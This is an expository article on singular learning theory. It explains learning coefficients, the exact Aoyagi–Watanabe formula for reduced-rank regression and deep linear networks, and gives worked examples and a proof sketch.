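# Learning coefficients of reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks

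## What a learning coefficient is, and why products of matrices are singular

In Bayesian statistics, a learning coefficient measures how complex a model is near the parameters that fit best. Classical statistics uses a cruder measure, half the number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard tool for choosing between models, penalizes a model by half its parameter count times the logarithm of the sample size. This penalty is right as long as a single parameter setting fits best and the loss curves upward in every direction away from it. Neural networks generally break both conditions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so a whole set of weights fits best, often one that crosses itself. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s, handles such models by replacing half the parameter count with the learning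 coefficient, written λ.

For most networks, nobody can compute λ exactly, but the value is known for networks that only multiply matrices together. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found it for two matrices in 2005, and Aoyagi found it for any number of matrices in 2024. A single matrix can compute anything such a network can, but the geometry of the network's weights is complicated. Researchers who estimate λ numerically in large neural networks therefore check their estimates against the exact values for these simpler networks.

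### Volume near the best parameters

Take a model that assigns probability p(x|w) to an observation x, where w is a list of d real parameters in a bounded region, and suppose that the data come from a true distribution q(x). The average loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w). If w_0 is a parameter that minimizes it, the average excess loss is

K(w) = L(w) − L(w_0).

K is never negative, and the optimal set consists of the settings where K = 0. When the model can reproduce q exactly, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the model, the usual measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Everything below assumes this case, which statisticians call realizable.

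How much of the parameter space is nearly optimal? Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters with K(w) < ε. Watanabe showed that, under mild conditions, as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that a large share of settings do almost as well as the best. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, translate this into information: when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance ε costs λ extra bits of precision in the parameters.

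A second definition, equivalent to the first, is often easier to calculate with. Let φ(w) be the prior, the probability density over parameters before any data arrive, and consider

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral converges when z has a positive real part, and analytic continuation extends it to the rest of the complex plane, except for poles on the negative real axis. The largest pole is −λ and its order is m. Grouping the parameters by their excess loss t links the integral to volume by turning it into ∫ t^z dV(t). If V(t) = t^λ for t between 0 and 1, this equals λ/(z + λ), which has a pole at z = −λ. Each extra logarithmic factor in V raises the order of the pole by one. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) uses a third form of the same idea: the integral of 1/K^s near the optimal set is finite for s below λ and infinite above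 it.

### Two small cases, and the regular one

Two functions of two parameters, a and b, show what the definitions pick up.

For K = a² + b², the region K < ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The other definition gives the same values, because over the unit disc with a uniform weight, ζ(z) = π/(z + 1), which has a simple pole at −1.

For K = (ab)², take the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. The region K < ε is now the part with |ab| < √ε, which hugs both axes. Where |a| is below √ε, b is free, and elsewhere |b| must stay below √ε/|a|. Adding up the area gives

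V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε).

The second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The zeta function is ζ(z) = 4/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −1/2. At ε = 0.0001, the region around the axes has an area of about 0.22, compared with about 0.0003 for the disc.

Two rules give the same answers without integration. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) state them in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* for nonnegative functions that share no variables. The learning coefficient of a sum is the sum of the learning coefficients, and its multiplicity is the sum of the multiplicities minus one. A product has the smaller of the learning coefficients, with the corresponding multiplicity. If the coefficients are equal, the multiplicities add. Since a single square a² has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, the rules give both cases.

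The first case is the simplest example of a regular model, which has a unique best parameter w_0 and a loss that curves upward in every direction around it. Near w_0, the K of a regular model lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance |w − w_0|². The region K < ε therefore contains one ball and fits inside another, both with radius proportional to √ε. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so V(ε) scales as ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2 and m = 1. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) proves this result from the same two bounds.

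In a singular model, meaning any model that is not regular, λ is at most d/2 and usually smaller, provided the prior is positive on the optimal set. Jeffreys' prior, a common default in Bayesian statistics, fails this condition because it is zero at singularities. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes that λ is then at least d/2.

Unlike a parameter count, λ depends on the true distribution as well as the model. Lau and colleagues give an example with one parameter w between 0 and 1, where the model computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x) for two fixed functions f₁ and f₂. If f₁ generated the data, the best setting is w = 1, K is quadratic near it, and λ = 1/2. If f₂ generated the data, the best setting is w = 0, K behaves like w¹⁶ near it, and λ = 1/16. In a product of matrices, λ similarly depends on the rank of the true matrix.

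### Free energy and generalization error

Watanabe's theory ties λ to two quantities that statisticians care about. One is the Bayesian free energy F_n, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to n observations after averaging over the prior. A lower free energy means a better account of the data, and Bayesian model selection picks the model with the lowest. Writing L_n(w_0) for the average loss of the best parameter on the sample, Watanabe's expansion is

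F_n = n L_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

A rough argument shows where the middle terms come from. Dividing the marginal likelihood by the probability that the best parameter assigns to the data leaves roughly the integral of e^(−nK(w)) over the prior. Parameters with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the integral is about the size of V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the expansion reduces to the BIC.

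The other quantity is the generalization error G_n, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian prediction for a new observation. That prediction averages the model over the posterior, the distribution of parameters after seeing the data. It equals the probability of n + 1 observations divided by the probability of n, so free energy and generalization error are closely linked. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, writes the link as

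E[G_n] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n] − S,

where E is the average over samples and S is the entropy of the true distribution. The linear term of the free energy cancels against S. What is left is mostly λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or about λ/n. (A full proof also has to control how the bounded remainder changes from n to n + 1.) A regular model with 100 parameters thus has an expected error of about 50/n. A singular model with the same number of parameters and λ = 20 reaches the same error with 40% of the data.

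Both results concern averages over many parameter settings, over the prior for the free energy and over the posterior for the prediction. Gradient descent produces a single setting of the weights, and Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the connection with generalization also holds in that case.

### Networks that multiply matrices

A deep linear network has L layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Its widths are d_0 for the input, d_1 to d_(L−1) for the hidden layers and d_L for the output. The weight matrix W_i has d_i rows and d_(i−1) columns, and the network turns an input x into W_L⋯W_1x. To make this a statistical model, add Gaussian noise:

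y = W_L⋯W_1x + noise,

with the same variance σ² in every output coordinate. The number of parameters is d = d_0d_1 + d_1d_2 + … + d_(L−1)d_L. With two layers the model is reduced-rank regression, which is linear regression with the coefficient matrix W_2W_1. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and the rank of W_2W_1 cannot exceed the hidden width d_1. Suppose that the data come from a true matrix B of rank r, with r no larger than any of the widths, so that some choice of weights reproduces B.

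The excess loss has a simple form. The noise is the same in the model and in the truth, and comparing two Gaussian distributions with equal variance leaves only the distance between their means. With D = W_L⋯W_1 − B,

K(w) = (1/2σ²) · E|Dx|².

Let Σ be the average of the matrix xxᵀ over inputs. Then E|Dx|² is the trace of DΣDᵀ, which lies between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue of Σ times ‖D‖², the sum of the squared entries of D. The smallest eigenvalue is positive unless all inputs lie in some lower-dimensional subspace. So K lies between two positive multiples of

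‖W_L⋯W_1 − B‖².

Multiplying K by a constant only rescales ε, which changes c in the volume formula but neither λ nor m. We can therefore find λ and m by studying the matrices alone, without considering the noise level or the details of the input distribution. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, proves the same two-sided bound for linear networks that also add a constant vector at each layer.

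These models are singular because different weights can compute the same function. For any hidden layer i and any invertible d_i × d_i matrix G, replacing W_i with GW_i and W_(i+1) with W_(i+1)G⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, because G⁻¹ and G cancel. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, contrast this with the case L = 1, which has no hidden layer. There the only optimum is W_1 = B, and the model is regular with λ = d_0d_1/2. With two or more layers there are many optima, and they form an algebraic variety, which is the set of solutions to a system of polynomial equations.

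The smallest example has widths 1, 1 and 1. The weights are numbers a and b, the true matrix is a number t, and K is proportional to (ab − t)². If t is not zero, the optimal set is the hyperbola ab = t. The symmetry sends (a, b) to (ga, b/g) for any nonzero g, and it can take any point of the hyperbola to any other. The hyperbola is smooth, so u = ab − t can serve as a coordinate near it, K is proportional to u², and λ = 1/2 with m = 1. If t = 0, K is proportional to the function (ab)² from above, and the optimal set consists of the two axes. The symmetry now moves points along each axis but fixes the origin, and no g takes a nonzero point on one axis to the other axis. Dropping the true rank from 1 to 0 therefore produces a crossing, along with optima that compute the same function but are not related by the symmetry. As a result, dividing out the symmetry and counting the remaining parameters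 is not enough to determine λ.

Invertible matrices at the two ends of the network, by contrast, change the function, turning B into G_LBG_0⁻¹, but they alter the squared distance by at most a constant factor. Suitable choices of G_L and G_0 turn any matrix of rank r into one with r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so λ and m depend on the true matrix only through r.

### Codimension, and the value at a single optimum

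Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi state that, for a general nonnegative loss of this kind, λ is at most half the codimension of the optimal set. The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set, where the dimension is that of its highest-dimensional pieces. In the plane, for example, the two axes together have codimension 1, and a single point has codimension 2.

Near a smooth point on a piece of the optimal set with the largest dimension, we can choose coordinates in which the piece is the set u_1 = … = u_c = 0, where c is its codimension. K is zero on this set and never negative, so its slope is also zero there, and nearby K is at most a constant multiple of u_1² + … + u_c². The region K < ε therefore contains a tube with a radius proportional to √ε and a volume proportional to ε^(c/2). The volume of the whole region can't shrink faster than the volume of the tube as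 ε goes to zero, so its exponent λ is at most c/2.

Both small cases reach this bound, but not every model does. In a 2012 paper, Watanabe analyzes a neural network with three weights for which K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, where c is now the third weight. The optimal set consists of two lines, so half the codimension is 1. λ is 3/4, which is less than both this and half the parameter count, 3/2.

The local learning coefficient at an optimum comes from the same volume formula as the global λ, restricted to a small ball around that point. The global λ is the smallest of these local values. For example, take a linear network with widths 1, 1 and 2 and a true matrix of zero. If the first-layer weight is a and the second-layer weights are b and c, K is proportional to a²(b² + c²). The optimal set is the plane a = 0 together with the line b = c = 0. On the line, away from the origin, K behaves like b²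 + c² and the local value is 1. On the plane the local value is 1/2, so the global λ is also 1/2, while half the parameter count is 3/2. As the sample size n grows, the ratio of the posterior probability near a point on the plane to that near a point on the line, away from the origin, grows in proportion to √n.

The ball has to be small because a larger one can include more degenerate optima, which would set the exponent. For example, a ball of radius 0.2 around the point a = 0.1 on the line reaches the plane, where the optima are more degenerate. Two optima can also have the same λ but different m. For K = (ab)², every point on the axes has λ = 1/2, but only the origin has m = 2. Aoyagi calls an optimum most efficient if it has the smallest λ and, among optima with that λ, the largest m. The exact formulas of 2005 and 2024 give λ at such an optimum, and λ may be larger at other optima of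 the same network.

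## The 2005 formula for reduced-rank regression

Statisticians use reduced-rank regression to predict several outputs at once when only a few combinations of the inputs seem to matter. With six inputs and five outputs, ordinary linear regression fits a 5 × 6 matrix with 30 free entries. Sending the inputs through a hidden layer of width 4 limits the matrix to rank at most 4. Statisticians rarely know the true rank r, so they may well choose a hidden layer wider than the data require. The surplus hidden units must then contribute nothing to the output, which they can do in many ways.

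Before 2005, researchers knew that the usual theory failed for such models but could only bound the Bayesian error. In *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases* (1999), Fukumizu studied maximum likelihood, which picks the single best-fitting matrix. He found that when the true map needs fewer hidden units than the network has, the expected error is larger than the usual theory predicts and depends on the rank of the true map. For Bayesian prediction, Kazuho Watanabe and Sumio Watanabe published upper bounds for reduced-rank regression in 2003, but the true λ may be well below an upper bound. In *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (2005), Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found the exact value of λ for all widths and true ranks.

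### The four cases

Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, restates the theorem in full. It is easiest to state with the abbreviation

Q = 2(d_1 + r)(d_0 + d_2) − (d_0 − d_2)² − (d_1 + r)².

The learning coefficient and its multiplicity are then:

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| d_0 + d_1 < d_2 + r | (d_0d_1 − d_1r + d_2r)/2 | 1 |
| d_1 + d_2 < d_0 + r | (d_1d_2 − d_1r + d_0r)/2 | 1 |
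| d_0 + d_2 < d_1 + r | d_0d_2/2 | 1 |
| None of these, and d_0 + d_1 + d_2 + r is even | Q/8 | 1 |
| None of these, and d_0 + d_1 + d_2 + r is odd | (Q + 1)/8 | 2 |

The last two rows form the middle case. At most one of the three inequalities can hold. When the two sides of an inequality are equal, the formula for that inequality agrees with the formula for the middle case.

The formulas look less arbitrary after subtracting r from every width. Call s_i = d_i − r the spare width of a layer, the room left over once the true map has taken up r directions. The three inequalities become s_2 > s_0 + s_1, s_0 > s_1 + s_2 and s_1 > s_0 + s_2. Each of them holds when one spare width exceeds the sum of the other two. Some algebra then puts every case in the same form:

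λ = r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2 + C/2.

The first term is half the number of independent values in a d_2 × d_0 matrix of rank r. For rank 1, such a matrix is a column of d_2 numbers times a row of d_0 numbers. Only d_0 + d_2 − 1 of these numbers are independent, because doubling the column and halving the row gives the same matrix.

The second term is the cost of the spare width. If the largest spare width exceeds the sum of the other two, C is the product of those two. Otherwise C is

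(2s_0s_1 + 2s_1s_2 + 2s_0s_2 − s_0² − s_1² − s_2²)/4,

rounded up to a whole number. The rounding is where the extra 1/8 in the odd case comes from, and it makes λ a multiple of 1/2 in every case.

Roughly speaking, C counts the independent conditions that the weights must meet for the spare hidden units to add nothing to the output. A hidden unit adds nothing if all its incoming weights are zero, or if all its outgoing weights are. If the output layer is by far the widest, so that s_2 > s_0 + s_1, each spare unit has fewer incoming weights than outgoing ones. Setting the incoming weights to zero then takes the fewest conditions, s_0s_1 in total. If the input layer is by far the widest, setting the outgoing weights to zero takes the fewest, s_1s_2.

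If the hidden layer is very wide, the first layer can send its output along some hidden directions while the second layer reads from others, so neither matrix has to lose rank. The only remaining conditions are that the s_0s_2 spare entries of the product vanish. Adding the two terms gives λ = d_0d_2/2, the value for ordinary regression with a single matrix.

In the middle case the cheapest solution is a mixture, with some spare units silent because of their incoming weights and the rest because of their outgoing weights. The numbers of units on the two sides have to be whole. When d_0 + d_1 + d_2 + r is odd, the ideal split falls halfway between two whole-number splits, which tie, and the tie makes m = 2. (This counting only suggests the answer, since the proof also has to rule out more degenerate optima with a smaller value.)

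The theorem gives the same values as the earlier direct calculations for the networks with widths 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 2.

### A network with widths 6, 4 and 5

A network with six inputs, four hidden units and five outputs has 6·4 + 4·5 = 44 weights, so half the parameter count is 22. The true rank can be any integer from 0 to 4.

| True rank r | Spare widths | r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2 | C/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
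| 0 | 6, 4, 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 0, 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 1 |

At r = 0, none of the three inequalities holds and the total 6 + 4 + 5 + 0 is odd, so λ = (2·4·11 − 1 − 16 + 1)/8 = 9. At r = 4, the total is also odd, but m = 1 because d_1 + d_2 = 9 is less than d_0 + r = 10, so the middle case does not apply. Here λ = (20 − 16 + 24)/2 = 14.

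λ rises with the true rank because the loss becomes curved in more directions, so a smaller share of weight settings is nearly optimal. When the true map doesn't need a hidden unit and all the unit's weights are near zero, its contribution to the output is a product of two small weights, one incoming and one outgoing, and changing either one barely affects the loss. Once the unit carries part of the true map, its weights are no longer near zero, and a small change to either one shifts the output in proportion. In the table, going from rank 0 to rank 1 adds 5 for the values that now have to be right and subtracts only 3.5 for the reduced spare width.

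For fixed layer widths, raising the true rank never lowers λ. It leaves λ unchanged when the hidden layer is so wide that λ is already d_0d_2/2.

Even at r = 4, where every hidden unit is needed, λ is 14 rather than 22 because the hidden layer has a symmetry. Inserting an invertible matrix G and its inverse between the two weight matrices leaves their product unchanged. G is 4 × 4 and has d_1² = 16 free entries, so at every optimum the weights can move in 16 directions without changing the function. At full rank these are the only such directions. The optimal set is smooth and the loss is quadratic in the remaining 44 − 16 = 28 directions, so λ = 28/2 = 14. The same argument gives λ = (d_0d_1 + d_1d_2 − d_1²)/2 whenever the rank of the true matrix equals the hidden width.

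At lower ranks the gap between the learning coefficient and 22 widens, reaching 13 at r = 0. Subtracting the 16 symmetry directions from the parameter count accounts for 8 of the 13. The other 5 come from optima where the matrices lose rank and that the symmetry doesn't connect to one another.

Ordinary regression with a single 5 × 6 matrix has 30 parameters and λ = 15. The two-layer network has 14 more parameters, but its λ is lower at every possible true rank. Judged by half the parameter count, the two-layer network would look more complex, at 22 against 15.

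### Widening the hidden layer

With the same six inputs, five outputs and true matrix of zero, λ increases as the hidden layer widens. It is 9 at width 4, 12 at width 6, 14 at width 8 and 15 at width 10, and it stays at 15 for all larger widths. Half the parameter count keeps growing, from 55 at width 10 to 550 at width 100. If the true rank is 4, λ is 14 at width 4 and reaches 15 at width 6.

The learning coefficient λ is at most d_0d_2/2, half the number of entries in the product W_2W_1. When both weight matrices are drawn at random from the prior, the excess loss is below ε only if each of the product's 30 entries lies within roughly √ε of its true value. If the joint density of the entries is positive and finite near the true matrix, this happens with probability proportional to (√ε)^30 = ε^15, so λ = 15.

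When the hidden layer is narrow and the true matrix is zero, the density is not ordinary, because products of small weights concentrate near zero. Near-optimal settings are therefore more common, and λ is smaller. Each extra hidden unit adds another random term to each matrix entry, which spreads the values out and weakens the concentration. At width 10 the density diverges only logarithmically at zero, so λ is 15 but m is still 2. From width 11 on, λ stays at 15 and m is 1.

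The optimal set is singular however wide the hidden layer is. For example, when the true matrix is zero, the set always contains the point where all weights are zero, and different pieces of its smooth part meet there. Above the threshold, such points have the same λ as their neighbours.

A tenfold wider hidden layer can therefore cost nothing in the leading term of the Bayesian error. This is a property of networks without a nonlinearity. Aoyagi also gives an exact formula for networks with one input and hidden units that apply the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function. For one output, H hidden units and a true function of zero, it reduces to

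λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

where i is the largest whole number whose square is at most H. With 100 hidden units, λ is 210/42 = 5, compared with 1/2 for a linear network of the same widths and 100 for half the parameter count. In the tanh network λ grows roughly as half the square root of the width, with no ceiling.

### What the values mean for prediction error

For a model that can reproduce the truth, Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, gives the next term in the expected generalization error as well:

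E[G_n] ≈ λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n).

For the 6-4-5 network with n = 1,000 observations, the expected error at true rank 4 is about 14/1,000 = 0.014. At true rank 0, the leading term is 0.009, and the correction for m = 2 lowers it by about 0.00014. A regular model with 44 parameters would have an error of 0.022 and would need about 2,440 observations to reach 0.009.

These errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences. If the noise has variance 1, twice the error closely approximates the squared distance between the predicted and true mean outputs. At true rank 4, this squared distance is 0.028, or about 0.0056 for each of the five outputs.

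Maximum likelihood does much worse at rank 0. Suppose again that the noise has variance 1, and that the inputs are rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. If the true matrix is zero, the unrestricted least-squares estimate is pure noise, with 30 entries that each have a variance of about 1/n. The best-fitting matrix of rank 4 keeps the four strongest directions of this noise and drops the fifth. In units of 1/n, the total squared size of the noise is 30 on average, and the dropped direction accounts for only 0.4. The expected error is therefore about 29.6/(2n) = 14.8/n, or 0.0148 at n = 1,000, well above the Bayesian 0.009. It also exceeds the 14/n that the usual theory predicts for the 28 parameter directions left after removing the symmetry, in line with Fukumizu's finding.

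The Bayesian advantage comes from averaging over the posterior, which can require a lot of computation. In *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in an Empirical Bayes Approach*, Nakajima and Watanabe (2005) looked for a method that requires less computation for the same networks. They treated part of the weights as hyperparameters, which are set from the data before the averaging starts. For large samples, this amounts to James–Stein-type shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward zero and sets the weakest ones to exactly zero. They found that in typical cases its error behaves much like that of full Bayesian estimation. So much of the gain at low rank seems to come from shrinking directions that maximum likelihood fits to noise.

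### Assumptions

The theorem assumes that the network can reproduce the true matrix, so r can't exceed the hidden width. If the true matrix in the 6-4-5 example had rank 5, no choice of weights would match it and the formula would not apply. For the same reason, the formula does not apply to data from a nonlinear function.

The prior must be positive at the optima. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, likewise assumes for singular models in general that the prior is positive at every parameter that reproduces the truth. Aoyagi proves that λ and m at an optimum are the same for all smooth priors that are nonzero there, so the shape of the prior has no further effect. A prior that vanishes at the optima can change λ. In the network with widths 1, 1 and 1 and a true value of zero, a prior proportional to |ab| turns the zeta function into an integral of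 |ab|^(2z+1). Its largest pole is at −1 instead of −1/2, which doubles λ.

The inputs must vary in all d_0 directions, meaning that their covariance matrix must have full rank. If they don't, some combinations of first-layer weights never affect the output, and d_0 must be replaced by the number of directions in which the inputs do vary. For example, if the six inputs of the 6-4-5 network always lie in a five-dimensional subspace, it is treated as a 5-4-5 network, which lowers λ from 9 to 8 at true rank 0.

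Finally, the theorem describes the limit as n goes to infinity with the widths fixed. How large n has to be depends on the true matrix, especially its smallest nonzero singular value, which measures the strength of its weakest direction. Suppose the true matrix has rank 4 but this singular value is only 0.001. With 1,000 observations and noise of variance 1, the sampling error in that value is around 0.03, so the data can't distinguish the matrix from one of rank 3. The expected error will be closer to 13/n, the value for rank 3, than to 14/n, the value for rank 4. The transition between the two is gradual as n grows, and the rank 4 value applies only after well over a million observations.

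### Why a complete answer was unusual

Few singular models have a formula that covers every case. In *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Imai (2019) wrote that few values were known and that finding them was still challenging. In 2024 Kurumadani cited reduced-rank regression as a singular model with exact values, and noted that there was no broadly applicable method for other singular models. Kurumadani's method gives λ at many of the smooth points of an optimal set, which is enough to bound the global value from above. In one case of reduced-rank regression, it agreed with the 2005 result.

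Exact results for related models tend to require restrictions. For the tanh networks above, Aoyagi has exact values when there is one input, but only upper bounds, and a conjecture that they are exact, when there are several. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network of binary units with one visible and one hidden layer. For a machine with L visible and K hidden units, Aoyagi finds λ = LK/4 when L is larger than K and all the true weights are zero. For many other true weights, the survey gives only a lower and an upper bound.

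λ is hard to compute for reduced-rank regression partly because a common shortcut fails. For many polynomials, the Newton polyhedron, a shape built from the exponents of the polynomial's terms, gives λ without any change of coordinates. This method requires that the terms on the shape's boundary don't cancel in a degenerate way. Aoyagi points out that the singularities of reduced-rank regression violate this condition and are not isolated. Hirose tried to automate the alternative, which is to change coordinates repeatedly until the polynomial becomes a product of powers. Hirose's procedure gives the exact λ for sums of two products of powers, but guarantees only an upper bound for longer sums. The squared distance ‖W_2W_1 − B‖² has many more than two terms, and Aoyagi and Watanabe had to use its matrix structure to resolve it completely.

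## How the 2005 formula is proved

In the 2005 formula, λ is half the number of independent conditions on the weights. Linear algebra is enough to find this number, and half of it is an upper bound on λ. Proving that λ isn't smaller takes more work. Aoyagi and Watanabe had to resolve the singularities of the loss, which means finding coordinates in which the loss near an optimum becomes a product of powers. One simplification of the loss and one of the network make both halves of the proof much easier.

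### Replacing the loss with a simpler one

Up to constant factors, K is ‖W_2W_1 − B‖², a sum of d_0d_2 squares, one for each entry of the matrix. The entries overlap, and Aoyagi uses a lemma throughout to remove the overlap. Analytic functions f_1, …, f_n, which have convergent power series near the optimum, generate an ideal, the set of all combinations h_1f_1 + … + h_nf_n with analytic coefficients h_i. By the lemma, if g_1, …, g_k generate the same ideal, then f_1² + … + f_n² and g_1² + … + g_k² have the same λ and the same m.

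Each g is a combination of the f's with coefficients that are bounded near the optimum, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the g² is at most a constant times the sum of the f². The same argument with the f's and g's swapped gives the opposite inequality. Constant factors change neither λ nor m, so the two sums have the same λ and m. If the g's belong to the ideal but don't generate it, only the first inequality holds, and the λ of the g's is at most the λ of the f's.

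As an example, take x² + (y + xz)². The product xz is a multiple of x, so x and y + xz generate the same ideal as x and y. We can replace the function by x² + y², which has λ = 1.

The lemma also applies when each layer adds a constant vector. In a two-layer network, the constants b_1 and b_2 affect the output only through W_2b_1 + b_2, which can replace b_2 as a coordinate. Aoyagi deduces that the constants raise λ by half the number of outputs, provided the inputs are spread over a region of positive volume. In a network with widths 6, 4 and 5, the constants add nine parameters but raise λ by only 5/2.

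### Splitting off the true rank

Since λ and m depend on B only through its rank, we can take B to have r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now cut every layer into its first r units and the remaining s_i = d_i − r, and write the weights in blocks, with a semicolon before the second row:

W_1 = [P Q; R S],  W_2 = [E F; G H].

Here P and E are r × r, S is s_1 × s_0 and H is s_2 × s_1. At an optimum, W_2W_1 = B, so the first r columns of W_1 are independent. After reordering the hidden units, we can assume that P is invertible.

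The symmetry of the hidden layer allows us to multiply W_2 on the right by T = [P 0; R I] and W_1 on the left by T⁻¹ without changing the product. W_1 becomes [I Q′; 0 S′], with Q′ = P⁻¹Q and S′ = S − RP⁻¹Q, and W_2 becomes [E′ F; G′ H], with E′ = EP + FR and G′ = GP + HR. Multiplying out gives

W_2W_1 − B = [E′ − I, E′Q′ + FS′; G′, G′Q′ + HS′].

G′ is one of the four blocks, so the lemma lets us drop G′Q′ from the last one. Write C_1 = E′ − I, C_2 = G′ and C_3 = E′Q′ + FS′. Near the optimum, P is invertible and E′ is close to the identity, so the entries of C_1, C_2 and C_3 can replace E, G and Q as coordinates. The loss is then equivalent to the form that Hirose also uses:

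‖C_1‖² + ‖C_2‖² + ‖C_3‖² + ‖HS′‖².

The first three terms contain r² + r(d_2 − r) + r(d_0 − r) = r(d_0 + d_2 − r) coordinates, and each coordinate appears only as a square. Since the four terms share no variables, their learning coefficients add. Each square contributes 1/2 and has multiplicity 1, so together the squares add r(d_0 + d_2 − r)/2 to λ and do not change m. The last term, ‖HS′‖², is the loss of a two-layer network with widths s_0, s_1 and s_2 whose true matrix is zero. The loss no longer depends on the blocks P, R and F.

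For the 6-4-5 network with true rank 1, ten of the 44 weights become squares and contribute 5 to the learning coefficient. Another 27 belong to a network with widths 5, 3 and 4, for which the 2005 formula gives 5.5. The remaining seven have no effect. The total is 10.5, which matches the formula's value for the full network.

The remaining case is a network whose true matrix is zero. From here on, d_0, d_1 and d_2 are the widths of such a network, and when the true rank is positive, the spare widths replace them. The optimum with the smallest λ is the origin, where all the weights are zero. Multiplying every weight by t multiplies ‖W_2W_1‖² by t⁴, so the local λ is the same along the ray from the origin through any other optimum. Every small ball around the origin contains part of that ray, so λ at the origin can't exceed λ at any other optimum.

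### Counting dimensions

Suppose that W_2W_1 = 0 and that W_1 has rank a. Having rank a imposes (d_0 − a)(d_1 − a) conditions on W_1. If its upper left a × a block P is invertible, they are the entries of S − RP⁻¹Q, which must all vanish. W_2 must then send each of the a independent directions in the output of W_1 to zero, and each direction takes d_2 conditions. The pairs with a given a therefore form a smooth set of codimension

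c(a) = (d_0 − a)(d_1 − a) + a·d_2.

As for any smooth piece of an optimal set, the volume of a thin tube around it shows that λ ≤ c(a)/2. This holds for every a from 0 to the smaller of d_0 and d_1, and the smallest c(a) gives the best bound. For the 6-4-5 network the counts are:

| Rank a of W_1 | Conditions on W_1 | Conditions on W_2 | c(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
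| 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The minimum is 18, so λ is at most 9, which is the formula's value.

To find the minimum for all widths, expand the count:

c(a) = a² − (d_0 + d_1 − d_2)a + d_0d_1.

This is a parabola in a with its lowest point at (d_0 + d_1 − d_2)/2. If d_2 > d_0 + d_1, the lowest point is negative, the best choice is a = 0, and the minimum is d_0d_1. If d_0 > d_1 + d_2, the best choice is a = d_1, with minimum d_1d_2. If d_1 > d_0 + d_2, it is a = d_0, with minimum d_0d_2. Otherwise the lowest point lies within the allowed range, and the height of the parabola there is

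(2d_0d_1 + 2d_1d_2 + 2d_0d_2 − d_0² − d_1² − d_2²)/4.

When d_0 + d_1 + d_2 is odd, the lowest point falls halfway between two whole numbers. Both give a value of c that is 1/4 higher, which rounds the expression up to a whole number. These are the cases of the 2005 theorem. Hirose states the theorem directly as a minimum, which in terms of the spare widths reads

λ = ½·r(d_0 + d_2 − r) + ½·min over a of [(s_0 − a)(s_1 − a) + a·s_2].

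Setting the incoming weights of d_1 − a hidden units to zero takes d_0(d_1 − a) conditions, and setting the outgoing weights of the other a units to zero takes a·d_2. c(a) is smaller than this sum by a(d_1 − a), because the weights can also vanish along directions that don't line up with individual hidden units, and choosing an a-dimensional subspace of the d_1-dimensional hidden space involves a(d_1 − a) free parameters. In the 6-4-5 network with a = 2, the sum is 12 + 10 = 22, so c(2) = 22 − 4 = 18.

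The tie between a = 2 and a = 3 explains why m = 2. The optimal set has two pieces of dimension 44 − 18 = 26. On one piece, both matrices typically have rank 2, and on the other, W_1 typically has rank 3 and W_2 has rank 1. The pieces meet where W_1 has rank 2 and W_2 has rank 1. There, W_1 uses two of the four hidden directions, W_2 uses a third, and neither uses the fourth.

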